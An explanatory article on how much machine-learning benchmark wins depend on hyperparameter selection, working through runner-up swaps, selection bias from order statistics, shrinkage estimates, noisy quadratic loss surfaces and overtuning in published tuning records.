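# How far benchmark wins depend on hyperparameter selection: replacing the best tuned model with the runner-up

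## Tuned comparisons and what replacing the winner with the runner-up tests

A hyperparameter is a setting that a researcher fixes before training a machine-learning model, unlike the model's weights, which are learned from data during training. The best-known example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values for a method. Most methods work well under some configurations and badly under others, and it is hard to predict which will work well, so researchers try many and keep the best. This search is called hyperparameter tuning.

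Researchers usually compare tuned methods on a benchmark, a fixed task with fixed data. The comparison runs as follows:

1. The researchers divide the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. For each method they decide on a search space (the hyperparameters to vary and the ranges of values to draw from) and a tuning budget (the number of configurations to try, or the compute to spend).
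3. They train the method under each configuration and measure the result on the validation set. This gives every configuration a validation score.
4. They keep the configuration with the highest validation score.
5. They measure that one on the test set, and rank the methods by their test scores.

Tuning a method may take a hundred training runs, but the ranking shows the test score of only one. The runner-up, the configuration with the second-best validation score, is usually dropped at step 4, even if it scored only slightly lower than the winner. Repeating the comparison with the runner-up is a simple way to find out how much of a reported win depends on that step.

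### What a test score describes

A test score can describe one trained network with its current weights, a configuration that other people will retrain, or a method together with its tuning procedure. When researchers write that "method A outperforms method B", they normally mean the last of these.

Broader claims have more sources of uncertainty. For a claim about a single trained network, the main doubt is whether the test set is large enough, and an ordinary significance test deals with that. A claim about a configuration is also subject to seed noise, the variation in score when someone retrains the same configuration with different random numbers (for the initial weights, say, or the order of the training examples). A claim about a method also depends on the search, since another researcher who drew different configurations might have found a different winner.

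Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often a difference between two trained networks is mistaken for a difference between methods. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 copies of one neural network design for labelling words in sentences, varying only the random numbers, and split the copies into two equal groups. They then simulated 1,000 tuned comparisons, each time choosing the best of 50 copies from each group on the validation data and using a significance test to compare the two winners on the test set. Because both groups used the same method, a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 5% of comparisons, but it found one in 9% to 29%, depending on the task.

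The two winning networks often did differ, so the significance test was not at fault. The mistake was to conclude that the methods differed too. Validation scores were little help in finding the better copies, since their rank correlation with test scores ranged from about zero to 0.42. On one event-detection task, 95% of the paired winners scored within 1.3 points of each other on validation data, but the corresponding range on the test set was 3.7 points. When Reimers and Gurevych instead compared 25 retrained copies per side, the false positive rate fell back to about 5%.

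Reimers and Gurevych's explanation uses an invented case that is effectively a runner-up swap. Two networks from one method both score 78% on validation data. One has a true score of 80% and was unlucky, while the other has a true score of 76% and was lucky. On the test set they score 81% and 75%. A rival method scores 79%, so whether it wins depends on which of the tied networks the researcher submits. They add that the same thing can happen with two slightly different configurations of a method that involves no randomness. The argument is sound, but their experiments varied only the random numbers, so the claim about configurations is an inference they did not test.

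The choice of search space can also change which method wins. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) uses the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where different tuning choices lead to contradictory conclusions about which method is better. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives an example in which two optimizers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, use different rules to update the weights of the same small language model. Nesterov came out ahead when the grid had nine learning rates from 1 to 40, but Heavy Ball came out ahead when the grid had only four of those nine (10, 20, 30 and 40). The experiment repeated each pairing of optimizer and grid ten times, so one unlucky run does not explain the reversal.

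### The runner-up swap

A runner-up swap repeats a comparison with the runner-up in place of the chosen configuration, for one method or for both. Suppose a researcher tunes methods A and B and, unusually, records test scores for the top two configurations of each. A's chosen configuration scores 83.1 and its runner-up 82.6. B's chosen configuration scores 82.8 and its runner-up 82.9. The published result would be a lead of 0.3 points for A, but there are four possible leads:

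| A's lead over B | B's chosen configuration (82.8) | B's runner-up (82.9) |
|---|---|---|
| A's chosen configuration (83.1) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| A's runner-up (82.6) | −0.2 | −0.3 |

A wins with its chosen configuration and loses with its runner-up, whichever configuration B uses. Replacing A's chosen configuration with its runner-up lowers A's lead by 0.5 points, which is more than the published lead. Making the same replacement for B changes the lead by 0.1 points.

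B's runner-up scores 82.9 on the test set, higher than B's chosen configuration. This is legitimate because the configurations are ranked only by their validation scores. Switching to the runner-up because of its test score would be improper, since the researcher would then be tuning on the test set.

What a reversal means depends on the validation scores. If A's two configurations scored 84.0 and 83.9 on validation data, with noise of around half a point, they are in a near-tie, meaning that their scores differ by less than the noise. The researcher could easily have published the deficit of 0.2 instead. If the configurations had scored 84.0 and 81.0, the validation data would have given a good reason to reject the runner-up, and the swap would show only that A performs worse when it is tuned less well.

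Test scores are noisy too. If two methods are equally good and each test score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, their scores will differ by 0.34 points on average, which is more than A's published lead. So a single swap that reverses a small lead is weak evidence about the methods, though it does show that their order cannot be determined from the data.

Replacing only one method's best tuned model with its runner-up handicaps that method. If both are replaced, the handicap is about equal, provided the two hyperparameter searches were similar. It makes sense to report the lead in all four cases, with neither model replaced, either one replaced, or both replaced. For a benchmark that ranks many methods, Kendall's tau can summarize how much the replacements change the ranking. It measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for an identical order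 to −1 for a reversed one.

The swap is useful because it changes one thing at a time. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) compared seven algorithms for spotting unusual records while varying the datasets, metrics, hyperparameters and random seeds. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the settings. Such rankings are fragile, but that figure doesn't show how much of the fragility comes from hyperparameters. Few studies perform the swap, and researchers have to infer most of what they know about it from related experiments.

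### Why the best of many scores is too high

A validation score is the sum of a configuration's true performance and noise from the finite validation set and the random numbers used in training. At 83% accuracy, a validation set of about 5,600 examples produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, before adding any noise from training. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) credits Cawley and Talbot (2010) with showing that every selection criterion has both bias and variance, because it relies on a finite sample of data.

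If K configurations are equally good and each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation s, any one score picked in advance is right on average. The score the researcher picks for being highest is too high on average, because only luck put it above the others. Selection bias is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates the true performance of the configuration that got it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where analysts rank options by estimated value and then find the top one disappointing.

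The size of the bias follows from the theory of order statistics, which deals with the ranked values of a random sample. Write φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The expected value of the r-th highest of K draws is then, with a formula found in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

E(r, K) = K! / [(r−1)! (K−r)!] × ∫ x (1−Φ(x))^(r−1) Φ(x)^(K−r) φ(x) dx

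*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the expected maximum of K scores for K up to 200. The expected gap between first and second place follows from these values. Removing one of the K scores at random lowers the maximum to the second-highest score with probability 1/K and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected maximum of K−1 scores is therefore lower than that of K scores by the expected gap divided by K, so the expected gap is K times the difference between the two expected maxima. For K = 100, that is 100 × (2.5076 − 2.5040), or 0.36.

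| Equally good configurations tried | Expected top score above the truth | Expected second score above the truth | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s | 0 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.00s | 0.54s |
| 50 | 2.25s | 1.85s | 0.39s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 2.15s | 0.36s |
| 200 | 2.75s | 2.41s | 0.33s |

With noise of 0.5 points, the best of ten equally good configurations looks 0.77 points better than it is, and the best of a hundred looks 1.25 points better. A simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows the same growth. It gave two equally good systems unequal search budgets and reported each system's best score on the same data used to pick it. This inflated one system's score by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50, a ratio of 2.7, which matches the table's prediction.

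Step 5 of the usual comparison is meant to remove this inflation. Because the test set played no part in the selection, the kept configuration's test score is right on average. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that splitting the data removes the inflation only if the estimates are unbiased to begin with. It fails in many policy evaluations, where analysts must estimate outcomes that nobody observed. Prediction accuracy is an easier case because researchers can measure it directly on held-out data. But ranking the methods by their test scores brings some inflation back. If ten methods are equally good, the one that tops the leaderboard has the luckiest of ten test scores, so the arithmetic in the table applies again.

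### Second place in searches of different size

Runner-up swaps are difficult to interpret when the searches differ in size, because the average gap between winner and runner-up is larger in a smaller search, as the last column of the table shows. If A's researcher tried 10 configurations and B's tried 100, A's runner-up will on average score 0.54s below A's winner on validation data, while B's runner-up will score only 0.36s below B's winner.

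The gap keeps shrinking slowly as searches grow. A large-sample result quoted in R-bloggers' *maximal spacing around order statistics* implies a gap of about 0.30s for 1,000 configurations and 0.25s for 10,000. By the same result, the gap is approximately exponentially distributed, so values near zero are the most likely. Very close finishes should therefore be common in any large search, even without real similarity between good configurations.

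There are three reasonable ways to make swaps comparable. It is best to use more than one.

- **By rank.** Replace first place with second in every search. This is easy to carry out and to explain, but the step has a different size in each search.
- **By fraction of the search.** Replace the winner with the configuration at a fixed position, for example one-fifth of the way down the list, which is second place out of 10 or twentieth out of 100. Among equally good configurations, the second of 10 has about the same expected score as the sixteenth of 100, so this comes much closer to a like-for-like step. It still depends on the search space. If half the space contains useless settings, the top fifth is easier to reach.
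- **By validation margin.** Replace the winner with any configuration whose validation score lies within a fixed distance of the top, ideally a distance set by the noise. This tests near-ties directly, and it requires an estimate of the noise.

Resampling can supply part of that estimate. It involves drawing the validation material again with replacement, recomputing the scores, and counting how often the same configuration wins. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) did this for nine configurations of direct preference optimization, which trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. It resampled whole benchmarks, and the original winner stayed on top in 48% to 94% of resamples, depending on the model's size and how the benchmarks were combined. It left out the noise within each benchmark, so these percentages probably make the winners look somewhat more secure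 than they are.

### When some configurations really are better

Equally good configurations are a worst case. In a real search true quality varies, and a high validation score is partly deserved. Suppose that true quality varies across configurations with standard deviation t around an average m, that the noise has standard deviation s, and that both are normal. Quality then accounts for this share of the variation in validation scores:

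α = t² / (t² + s²)

The best estimate of the true quality of a configuration with validation score v is m + α(v − m), where m is the average score and α is the fraction of the score's distance from the average that is not attributed to luck. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Subtracting one configuration's estimate from another's cancels m, so the expected true gap between two configurations is α times the observed gap.

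Let quality spread and noise both be 0.5 points, and let the winner lead the runner-up by 0.3 points on validation data. The calculation has four steps:

1. The share α is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.
2. The expected true gap is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points.
3. Each configuration's true quality remains uncertain, with variance αs² = 0.125. The difference between two of them has twice that variance, 0.25, and so a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
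4. The runner-up is truly better if the true gap is below zero, which has probability Φ(−0.15 / 0.5) = Φ(−0.3), or about 38%.

Once m, t and s are known, a configuration's own score contains all the available information about its quality, so it doesn't matter that these two configurations ranked highest in a long search. In practice researchers have to estimate m, t and s, and the estimates are rough when there are few configurations.

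A validation gap of 0.3 points is ordinary under these assumptions. First and second place are on average 0.38 points apart in a search of 10 configurations and 0.25 points apart in a search of 100. The gap would have to reach about 1.6 points before the chance that the runner-up is truly better fell to 5%. These inputs are invented, but experiments have measured both the spacing of good configurations, in 1,024 training runs of each of three networks, and the frequency of wrong choices, in a reanalysis of tuning records.

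The calculation assumes that the noise in one configuration's score is independent of the noise in another's, which is usually false because all configurations are scored on the same validation examples. If many of those examples are hard, every score drops. The noise can be divided into a part that all configurations share and a part private to each. The shared part cancels when scores are subtracted, so it cannot change the ranking. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in two scores, only the private noise, of size s√(1−ρ), affects the choice.

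Shared examples therefore make the validation ranking more reliable than it would be with independent noise. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected true gap to 0.20 points and lowers to 31% the chance that the runner-up is truly better. With a correlation of 0.9, the figures are 0.27 points and 10%. The expected inflation of the top score shrinks by the same factor, √(1−ρ). The shared noise remains in the reported score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

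Some private noise always remains, because seed noise differs from run to run. A single value of ρ is also a simplification, because the correlation varies between pairs of configurations. Two configurations with nearly the same learning rate will tend to have more failures in common than two that are far apart in the search space. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) addresses how large the inflation can get under weaker assumptions.

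### An inflated score and a wrong choice

Selecting a configuration by noisy scores can overstate its performance, and it can also pick a configuration that is not the best. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, writes that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and does not imply that the decision was bad. Picking the highest score may well be the best anyone can do with the data, even though the score is misleading.

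Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express this distinction as an equation in *Valuing Winners*. They study randomized experiments in which a company tries several treatments, such as versions of a web page, and adopts the one with the best average outcome. Their treatments correspond to hyperparameter configurations. They compare the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value and with the true value of the best treatment. The difference between these two errors is the regret, the performance lost by not choosing the best treatment. Regret depends only on which treatment the company picks, not on its estimated score.

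With two options, both harms have simple formulas. Let Δ be the true gap between the options and D the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between their scores. The winner's score is too high by D × φ(Δ/D) on average, and the expected regret is Δ × Φ(−Δ/D).

| True gap Δ, in units of D | Average inflation of the winner's score | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected regret |
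|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40D | no worse option exists | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.30D | 23% | 0.17D |
| 1.5 | 0.13D | 7% | 0.10D |
| 3 | under 0.01D | 0.1% | under 0.01D |

Inflation is largest in an exact tie, where a wrong choice is impossible. Regret is largest when the true gap is about three-quarters of the noise, because smaller gaps matter less and larger gaps are easier to detect. The figures for three options in Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* show the same pattern. As the true separation between the options grows from 0 to 1 to 3 standard deviations of noise, the inflation falls from 0.85 to 0.54 to 0.07 of a standard deviation, and the chance of a correct choice rises from 33% to 73% to 98%. The original article gave the middle inflation figure as 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

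Berman and colleagues tested how well inflation can be corrected by estimating it and subtracting it. They simulated experiments with two treatments, 20 to 100 participants, and true differences from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Uncorrected scores were most inflated with small samples, large noise and near-ties. Several corrections use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data to estimate how far the top score tends to exceed the truth. In near-ties, some of these subtracted too much, leaving the winner's score too low on average.

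The version that draws very small samples performed worst. Out of 100 participants it draws only 7, and averages of 7 people are so much noisier than averages of the full data that the method subtracts far too much. A larger sample size reduces the problem, but Berman and colleagues found no theoretical guidance for choosing one. The usual theory for the ordinary bootstrap also fails at an exact tie, where the maximum of two averages has a kink.

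Picking the winner on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half avoids most of this bias. In the simulations, this kept the bias relative to the winner's own true value close to zero. But the choice is less reliable because it uses only half the data. If a true gap of 0.75D gives a 23% chance of picking the worse option with all the data, choosing on half the data raises that chance to about 30%. Picking the highest score in the full data gave the lowest regret, both in these simulations and in another set with up to ten treatments that Berman and colleagues matched to a commercial testing platform.

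Their treatments had separate participants, whereas configurations share validation examples, so the exact numbers do not carry over to tuning, but the warning about near-ties should. Subtracting a standard allowance for luck from each method's best validation score can change the order of two methods with close scores. A runner-up swap on untouched test data avoids that problem because selection has not inflated the test scores. If the two configurations are equally good, though, any change in the lead after the swap is test noise.

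## How close the runner-up is: 1,024 training runs of each of three networks

Replacing the best model with the runner-up lowers the score less when more configurations perform nearly as well as the best. The worked examples above assumed some spread of true quality among the configurations. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) measured that spread with much longer searches than most researchers can run. It uses 1,024 training runs of each of three networks, with every run's configuration drawn independently at random from the search space.

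Llama 33M is a small language model with 33 million weights, trained from scratch on web text from the SlimPajama collection. DeBERTaV3 is a language model already trained on general text, then trained further in these runs on MultiNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The DeBERTaV3 runs came from *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers on confidence bands for tuning curves, which plot the best score against the number of configurations tried. ResNet18 is an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

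| Network and task | Hyperparameters varied | Range of learning rates | Share of configurations in the quadratic region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33M on SlimPajama | 6 | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3 on MultiNLI | 5 | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 57% |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | 8 | 0.005 to 50 | 34% |

The last column gives the main result. Near the best configuration, the expected loss is roughly a quadratic function of the hyperparameters, and seed noise adds a normally distributed error. (Loss here means any score for which lower is better, including an error rate.) A quadratic is almost flat near its minimum, so small moves away from the optimum raise the loss very little, and moving twice as far raises it four times as much. This shape held for between a third and just over half of the configurations in the three searches.

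### From a quadratic loss to a distribution of scores

Mapping a loss surface in eight dimensions would take far more than 1,024 runs. Lourie and colleagues instead worked out what a quadratic surface would do to the scores from a random search, and then looked for that pattern. Without noise, the argument has four steps:

1. At the optimum the slope is zero, so the expected loss nearby is the best possible loss, a, plus a sum of squared distances from the optimum. Each squared distance has a weight that reflects how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Let g be the number of directions in which it curves at all.
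2. The configurations with a loss of y or better therefore fill an ellipsoid around the optimum. Its width in each of the g directions is proportional to √(y − a).
3. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the product of those widths, which is (y − a)^(g/2).
4. Close to the optimum, random search draws configurations almost uniformly, so the chance of landing inside the ellipsoid is proportional to its volume.

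Writing b for the loss at which this chance reaches 1 gives the distribution of scores:

F(y) = ((y − a) / (b − a))^(g/2), for y between a and b

F(y) is the probability that a randomly drawn configuration has a loss of y or lower. The parameter a is the loss of the best possible configuration, and b sets how tightly the scores cluster near a. When researchers fit the formula only to the lowest losses in a search, b is the loss at which the curve would reach 1 if it continued, so the worst run's loss may be far higher.

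Lourie and colleagues call g the effective number of hyperparameters. It is usually much smaller than the number searched, because the loss hardly changes in some directions of the search space. They estimated g at 2 for ResNet18 and two other image networks, AlexNet and ConvNext Tiny, in a search over seven hyperparameters. They estimated it at 1 for DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor DeBERTa, in a search over five. Networks that shared a search space had the same g, which suggests that g depends more on the hyperparameters than on the architecture.

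A low g makes good configurations common. If g is 1, about 32% of configurations have a loss within the best tenth of the range from a to b. The share is 10% if g is 2, 3% if g is 3 and 1% if g is 4. When g is low, two configurations can also have very different hyperparameters and almost the same loss if they differ mainly in the flat directions, so the runner-up in a search need not resemble the winner.

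Seed noise blurs this distribution. If each score is a draw from F plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s, the result is what Lourie and colleagues call the noisy quadratic distribution:

F(y) = Φ((y − b) / s) + ∫₀¹ v^(g/2) p(v) dv

Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and p is the density of a normal variable with mean (y − a)/(b − a) and standard deviation s/(b − a). Scores can now fall below a because a lucky run of an excellent configuration can beat the best possible average.

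The fitted curves stayed inside the 95% confidence bands around the observed scores in all three searches. Lourie and colleagues chose the edge of the quadratic region by eye, as the loosest threshold at which the curve still fitted well, so the shares in the table are approximate. The region was smaller for some other networks, containing 18% of the configurations for AlexNet and 20% for ConvNext Tiny. This matters little for a runner-up swap, because even 18% of a 50-configuration search is nine configurations, so the top two almost always lie inside the region.

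### Retraining the same configuration 128 times

Lourie and colleagues tested the strong assumption that the noise is normal, with the same spread for every configuration. They ranked the ResNet18 configurations by error rate and picked eight, at the 12.5th percentile, the 25th and so on up to the 100th, which was the best. They then retrained each one 128 times with different random numbers.

The scores of every configuration except the worst closely followed a normal distribution. The spread was large for the worst configurations and fell until about the 37.5th percentile, where it levelled off. The confidence intervals for the six configurations from that point up were all consistent with the same standard deviation, 0.12 percentage points of error rate. With 128 copies, the standard error of each estimated standard deviation is only about 6% of the estimate, so any differences in noise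 between the good configurations must be small.

On ImageNet, seed noise alone makes the scores of two equally good ResNet18 configurations, each trained once, differ by 0.14 points on average, which gives a yardstick for near-ties. This figure leaves out the noise from using a finite set of validation images, because all the copies were scored on the same images. Lourie and colleagues also did not retrain the runner-up. The next-best configuration they retrained was at the 87.5th percentile, more than a hundred places below the best in a search of 1,024.

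### The expected shortfall of first and second place

The distribution F does make it possible to calculate how far the runner-up falls behind. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derived the expected shortfall of the winner, meaning the difference between its loss and the best possible loss a. For K configurations without noise, and with k = 2/g, it is:

winner's expected shortfall = (b − a) × Γ(1 + k) × K! / Γ(K + 1 + k)

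Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The second-place result below is calculated here from the same distribution and appears in neither paper.

Let U be the probability F(y) for a configuration's loss y. U is uniform between 0 and 1, and the configuration's shortfall is (b − a) × U^k. The r-th smallest of K uniform draws has the density

K! / [(r−1)! (K−r)!] × u^(r−1) (1−u)^(K−r)

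Averaging u^k over this density gives Γ(r + k) × K! / [(r−1)! × Γ(K + 1 + k)]. Setting r to 1 reproduces the winner's formula. Setting r to 2 replaces Γ(1 + k) with Γ(2 + k), which equals (1 + k) × Γ(1 + k). Everything else is the same, so:

runner-up's expected shortfall = (1 + 2/g) × winner's expected shortfall

The ratio does not depend on the number of configurations or on the range of scores. If g is 2, the runner-up is on average twice as far from the optimum as the winner. If g is 1, it is three times as far, but both distances are then tiny. The next table shows the expected shortfalls for 50 configurations when b and a are 5 percentage points apart.

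| Effective number of hyperparameters, g | Winner's shortfall | Runner-up's shortfall | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 points | 0.011 points | 0.008 points |
| 2 | 0.10 points | 0.20 points | 0.10 points |
| 3 | 0.33 points | 0.55 points | 0.22 points |
| 4 | 0.62 points | 0.93 points | 0.31 points |

For g = 2, the winner's shortfall is the range divided by K + 1, or 5/51 = 0.098 points, and the runner-up's is twice that, 0.196. In a noiseless search, replacing the winner with the runner-up would therefore lower the method's score by about 0.1 points. On average, this would erase a published lead of 0.05 points but not one of half a point.

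Suppose seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, somewhat more than for ResNet18. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, nearly three times the gap. If one configuration is truly better by 0.1 points, the worse one gets the higher score about 36% of the time.

Noise also changes which configurations come first and second. With 50 configurations spread over 5 points, about two on average lie within 0.2 points of the optimum and about four within 0.4 points, and luck decides much of the order among them. Numerical integration over the noisy distribution gives the following averages for this example:

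- The configuration with the best validation score is truly 0.17 points short of the optimum, compared with 0.10 points without noise.
- The runner-up is truly 0.25 points short.
- The winner leads the runner-up by 0.17 points on validation data, but its true advantage is only 0.08 points.

About half of the observed lead is therefore luck. Replacing the best model with the runner-up would lower the score by 0.08 points on average. The test score of a single retrained copy has noise of 0.2 points, which could easily hide that loss.

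As the search gets longer, the true gap between the top two configurations under F shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/g), much faster than the gap in validation scores between equally good configurations. For g = 2 and a range of 5 points, the true gap falls from 0.10 points with 50 configurations to 0.005 points with 1,000. After a search that long, the choice between first and second place barely affects true performance, and a win that depends on that choice is smaller than the noise.

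### Small and large language models

Lourie and colleagues repeated this kind of search in 2026 for language models of seven sizes, from about 4 million to 268 million parameters (weights). All were versions of the Llama design, trained on educational web pages. The searches varied the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights towards zero) and four other hyperparameters. They measured loss in bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode a character of held-out text using the model's predictions.

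Good configurations became more common as the models grew. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and at 134 million parameters 28.1% did. More training data also made good configurations more common, mainly when the model was large. The estimates of g fell towards 1 as the models grew, but adding data affected them less.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a swap would worsen the score at each size. In a planning example, Lourie and colleagues take g to be 2 for small models and 1 for larger ones. With those values, both shares happen to imply a range b − a of about 1.27 bits per character, so the estimated difference between the two sizes comes entirely from g.

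| Model size | Within 0.1 bits of the best, out of 50 configurations | Winner's shortfall | Runner-up's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | about 4 | 0.025 bits | 0.050 bits |
| 134 million parameters | about 14 | 0.001 bits | 0.003 bits |

The runner-up is 0.025 bits per character worse than the winner at 4 million parameters and 0.002 worse at 134 million. If method A beat method B by 0.01 bits per character, replacing A's winner with its runner-up would on average erase that lead at 4 million parameters, but only a fifth of it at 134 million. The shortfalls in the table are averages calculated from a noiseless formula, not measured in actual swaps.

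Small models also need longer searches. *Small-Scale Experiments* calculates that 100 configurations with g = 2 get as close to the optimum as 14 with g = 1 or about 860 with g = 3. Lourie and colleagues needed many configurations to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the best loss from a model's size and its amount of training data. They could not see the pattern with 4 configurations per size, and it was still too faint to estimate with 16. The pattern was clear with 64, and the estimate was accurate with 256. The result of comparing two small models with 16 configurations each may therefore depend as much on luck in the two searches as on the methods.

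What it means when swapping in the runner-up reverses a result depends on the size of the model. In a small model with a short search, the runner-up may be a much worse configuration, so the reversal could just mean that the researcher needed to search longer. In a larger model, the two configurations are probably almost equally good, so a reversal suggests that the lead was within the noise.

There are several reasons for caution about the trend:

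- The fits did not allow g to fall below 1, so an estimate of 1 may just mean that g had reached the lower limit.
- The small models had far more runs than the large ones, with 867 configurations at 4 million parameters, 128 at 134 million and 64 at 268 million.
- All runs used the same random seeds. This kept the order of the training data constant, but left no measurement of seed noise to compare with a gap of 0.002 bits.
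- The figures depend on the search space. For a 34-million-parameter model at the end of training, Lourie and colleagues fitted the noisy quadratic to only the best 12% of configurations. Their 2025 search with a Llama model of nearly the same size had put 44% in the quadratic region, but it used different data and a different set of hyperparameters.

### Evidence from models with more than a billion parameters

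Other searches found a similar flat region in larger models, at least for the learning rate and the batch size. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models of up to 1 billion parameters and found a plateau around the best settings. They fitted a formula for choosing the two hyperparameters and tested it against 120 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The formula's settings produced a loss 0.09% above the lowest of the 120. Four older formulas gave quite different settings, but their losses were only 0.4% to 1% above the lowest.

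In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues likewise found that a quadratic fitted the loss well near the optimum in models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters. But they had trouble locating the optimum. For the largest model, which they held back as a test, the predicted learning rate differed from the best one in the grid by 37% on average.

When the loss is nearly flat around the best hyperparameters, they are hard to find, but the best loss is easy to estimate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested eight learning rates. Fitting a parabola to only three of them instead of all eight shifted the estimated best learning rate by 3.7% to 8.1%, but the estimated best loss by only 0.03% to 0.14%. The same flatness explains how a runner-up can have a noticeably different learning rate and almost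 the same score.

*CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code, describes a random search over learning rates and batch sizes at several scales. A wide range of settings came within 1% of the best validation loss, but performance worsened rapidly outside that range.

Two other studies found that larger models can be more sensitive. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters with learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They averaged the excess loss over this range and found that the average rose with model size. A technique that stabilizes training lowered the average, but it still rose with model size. Much of the average can come from high learning rates at which training breaks down, whereas the share of configurations close to the best doesn't depend on how bad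 the failures are. A large model can therefore have many good configurations and also some disastrous ones. The runner-up will rarely be disastrous after a long search, but it could be if a researcher has tried only three or four learning rates.

The result from Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) in *Mix, Don't Tune* is harder to reconcile with the trend because it concerns the area around good settings. They trained models on a small Arabic corpus, usually mixed with English, repeating the Arabic text up to 100 times, and tried 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay at each model size. At 380 million and 600 million parameters, the good settings formed one broad basin. At 1.43 billion, the basin shrank and broke up, and the loss changed more between neighbouring settings.

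Their training conditions were unusual, with heavily repeated data and a constant learning rate, so the result does not refute the trend that Lourie and colleagues found. But their models were more than five times as large as the largest in Lourie and colleagues' study. The assumption that a runner-up swap is nearly harmless in large models needs testing for each new training setup.

### Methods with unequal runners-up

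Two methods of the same size can also differ in how close their runners-up are. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares two versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Both contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a stable scale. The original version, post-norm, applies them after adding each block's output to its input, while pre-norm applies them before the block.

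Lourie and colleagues tried 128 pre-norm configurations at each of three model sizes. Because post-norm was harder to tune, they tried 511 post-norm configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. Pre-norm became much easier to tune as the models grew, but post-norm became only slightly easier. For the 134-million-parameter models at the end of training, they fitted the noisy quadratic to the best 50% of pre-norm configurations but only the best 10% of post-norm ones. Many post-norm configurations also clustered around a clearly worse loss.

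Replacing both winners with their runners-up would therefore tend to hurt post-norm more than pre-norm. With ten configurations each, pre-norm would have about five in its quadratic region and post-norm about one, so post-norm's runner-up would often come from outside the region and could be much worse than its winner. A larger pre-norm lead after the swap would show that post-norm is harder to tune, but would be little evidence of which version is better when both are well tuned.

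## How often validation picks a worse configuration: a reanalysis of tuning records

To find out how often validation noise puts a worse configuration first, researchers need the test score of every configuration in a search, including the rejected ones. Several groups have published such records, and Schneider, Bischl and Feurer reanalysed seven collections of them in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

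The reanalysis followed each search from its first training run to its last. The current choice at any point is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning means the current choice has a higher test error than an earlier choice in the same search, so stopping sooner would have given a better model.

### Overtuning with and without meta-overfitting

Write c₁, c₂ and so on up to c for the successive choices, where c₁ is the first configuration tried and c is the current choice. Let "best" be the lowest test error among all of them. Then:

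overtuning = test(c) − best

relative overtuning = (test(c) − best) / (test(c₁) − best)

meta-overfitting = test(c) − validation(c)

Relative overtuning is the fraction of the available gain that the search later lost. A value of 1 means the current choice is no better than the first configuration, and a value above 1 means it is worse. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the current choice's test error and its validation error, and selection bias usually causes this gap.

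A search with four configurations shows how these quantities differ:

| Configuration, in order | Validation error | Test error | Current choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 1 |
| 2 | 26% | 28% | 2 |
| 3 | 22% | 30% | 3 |
| 4 | 24% | 26% | 3 |

After two configurations, meta-overfitting is 2 points but overtuning is zero, because configuration 2 has a lower test error than configuration 1. After the third, meta-overfitting is 8 points and overtuning is 2 points. Relative overtuning is then 2 / (34 − 28), or 0.33.

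Overtuning can also occur when the final choice has no meta-overfitting. Suppose three configurations have validation errors of 34%, 31% and 30%, and test errors of 34%, 28% and 30%. The search selects the third, which has the same error on both sets, but the second is better and had a higher validation error only by chance. Schneider and colleagues proved that overtuning always requires a gap between validation and test error in at least one of the choices. If the gap is the same for all of them, it cannot change their order.

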